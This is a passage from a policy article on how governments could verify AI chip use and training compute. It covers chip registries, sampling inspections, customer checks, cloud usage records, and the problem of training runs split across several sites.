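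In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it harder to defend the claim that tracking is impossible. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before they could connect.

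### Registering and counting chips

A chip registry would record every chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the listed chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips and 5 per cent are missing. Inspectors who check 60 have about a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent are missing, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Inspectors would therefore find a large diversion quickly but could easily miss a few dozen chips.

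Inspectors also have to check that the chips are real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working copies of servers to stand in for equipment that had already gone, so a serial number on a label was not enough. They recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest using cryptography to verify a chip's identity while it is switched on.

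Inspectors could also have chips brought to them. The same paper proposes choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If the owner can't produce them, an investigation would follow. These requests would add little to normal maintenance, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors found that operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults. But the embassy would need secure storage and trained staff. Under an agreement with China, owners might also have to deliver some chips to the Chinese embassy, which many American companies would dislike.

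Registers can also be useful without inspections. Suppose manufacturers shipped a million chips to a region and the register accounts for 970,000. At the replacement rate in that study, faults would explain only about 4,500 of the 30,000 missing chips a year, so investigators would have a reason to look for the rest. They would need the manufacturers' figures, and owners would have to report every chip they scrapped or resold.

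A recent case suggests that shipping records may help only after servers have been diverted if nobody checks them earlier. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The records helped explain where the servers had come from, but only after they had turned up in China.

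A seller's own count is weaker evidence than an independent one. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of its processors at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If an agreement depended on that number, another government would want inspectors independent of Nvidia to repeat the count.

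### Identifying the customer

Even a perfect count of chips would not have shown who was using the Jakarta cluster. A satellite could have photographed the data centre, a delay test could have confirmed that its chips were in Indonesia, and a registry could have correctly listed Indosat as their owner. Of the methods discussed here, only asking Indosat or inspecting its records could have revealed that INF Tech was the tenant.

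Banks face a similar problem with customers who hide behind shell companies, and they have to perform *know-your-customer* checks before opening an account. Avellar and Grunewald want chip exporters to do more of these checks in high-risk cases. An exporter would collect details of the customer's registration, ownership, senior managers, intended use and data-centre addresses, and compare the names with government blacklists. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as only moderately effective, because a determined buyer can conceal its ownership. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its normal business.

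These checks usually happen before a sale, and a tenant can change afterwards. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access therefore requires exporters to warn buyers that a later change of tenant may need a licence, according to National Law Review. Exporters are also expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. American officials could examine those records, but they would learn about a new tenant only if the operator had done its checks properly and kept them up to date.

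Cloud providers' usage records are more informative, because providers need to record how many chips each customer used, and for how long, to bill them. An auditor can calculate the amount of computation by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the time they ran and their *utilisation* (the share of top speed they reached). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them running for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft treaty's limit for training a new model.

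The number of chips and the hours should be fairly accurate, but the provider may not measure utilisation. If the auditor assumed 40 per cent and the true figure was 20, the compute estimate would be double the true amount. This error wouldn't matter for a cap on how many chips a customer may rent, but it could determine whether the auditor finds that a customer has broken a limit on the size of a training run.

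The total also doesn't show what the customer computed. The same 10²⁴ operations could have trained a new model or run an existing one to answer questions. Cryptographic checks of a chip's software don't show this either. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing* system can confirm that a chip has the expected built-in software and security settings, but *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on another way to locate chips, notes that it gives no information about where the chip is. Even an inspector who knew a chip's identity and location might not know what the customer had used it for.

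Inspecting a customer's computation would bring inspectors closest to the customer's secrets. The technology trade group ITI argued in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the act's mere suggestion of possible "workload verification methods" would make foreign customers more worried about privacy. Such objections can stop an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The paper proposes inspecting only the largest clusters.

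Some operators may offer more information to win business. G42 is developing an assurance framework to make the use of its compute more transparent, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The framework is meant for Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. A rival outside that group would still need its own access to the records or an auditor both sides trusted.

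### Who has to cooperate?

The methods that depend least on other people's consent also reveal the least about the tenant:

| Method | What it can show | Host state's consent | Operator's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their approximate power | Not needed | Not needed |
| Suppliers' sales records | How many chips went to which buyers | Not needed if the suppliers are elsewhere | Not needed |
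| Electricity records | How much power a site uses | Usually needed | Needed if the utility won't share them |
| Signal delay | Greatest distance of a chip from a landmark | Not needed technically, but the host could forbid it | Needed |
| On-site count | Which chips are in the building | Needed | Needed |
| Customer and usage records | Who rented the chips, and how much they used | Not always needed, but the host could forbid disclosure | Needed |

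Washington could order Microsoft to report who uses its clusters in the UAE, though this might conflict with Emirati law. China has no comparable power over Microsoft's clusters in the Gulf, so Beijing would depend on what Washington and Abu Dhabi agreed to share.

On-site counts need the most consent, and the host has to give it before any suspicion arises. If inspectors first ask to enter a cluster during a crisis, the host government can delay them for days by arguing about visas, and a tenant could finish a lot of work in that time.

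### Training at several sites

The main objection to watching large clusters is that a developer could instead train a model at several smaller sites, each of which would look unimportant by itself. According to the RAND study, this kind of training is becoming more successful and makes hidden development harder to find by satellite.

Large companies already link data centres, mostly because no single site has enough electricity. Google trained one of its Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was connecting new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they could work on the same jobs. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that a company could spread a very large training run over sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expected developers to prefer bigger campuses while they could get the power. A run spread over distant sites needs fast private connections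 and a lot of engineering. It also needs roughly as many chips as a run in one place, and more if the distance makes them less efficient.

Several groups have trained models over the ordinary internet using scattered computers, and their runs have been growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest such run at the end of 2025 used only about a thousandth of the computation that went into the leading models, though that ratio may have changed since. This suggests that the near-term worry is a wealthy company with a dozen substantial sites rather than thousands of small computers in people's homes. Such a company's buildings and chip purchases are hard to conceal.

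One response is to set a very low threshold for a single site. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster that size draws only about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles. No satellite could find it in a city, so the rule would rely on sales records and inspections. The rule would also cover many universities and small businesses that have no plans to train an advanced model.

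A better response is to limit the total compute that a firm controls. Suppose a firm uses 2,000 H100-equivalents at each of ten sites, and an agreement requires monitoring above 5,000. No single site would reach that threshold, but if it applied to the firm's total of 20,000, all ten sites would need monitoring. The American remote access rule does this in part by adding up linked data centres. A limit on the firm's total would also cover unconnected sites, so inspectors would not have to prove that the sites were working on the same model.

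But somebody would have to add up the total. A registry could do it for chips that the company owned, but the company might rent from ten operators in six countries, and each would see only its own share. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers exchange information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud. This would work only if they used the same rules to identify a customer and its subsidiaries. If one of the ten operators was in a country outside the agreement and refused to share its records, the company's total would be 18,000 instead of 20,000, still far above the threshold. If eight refused, the total would be 4,000, and the company would appear to comply.
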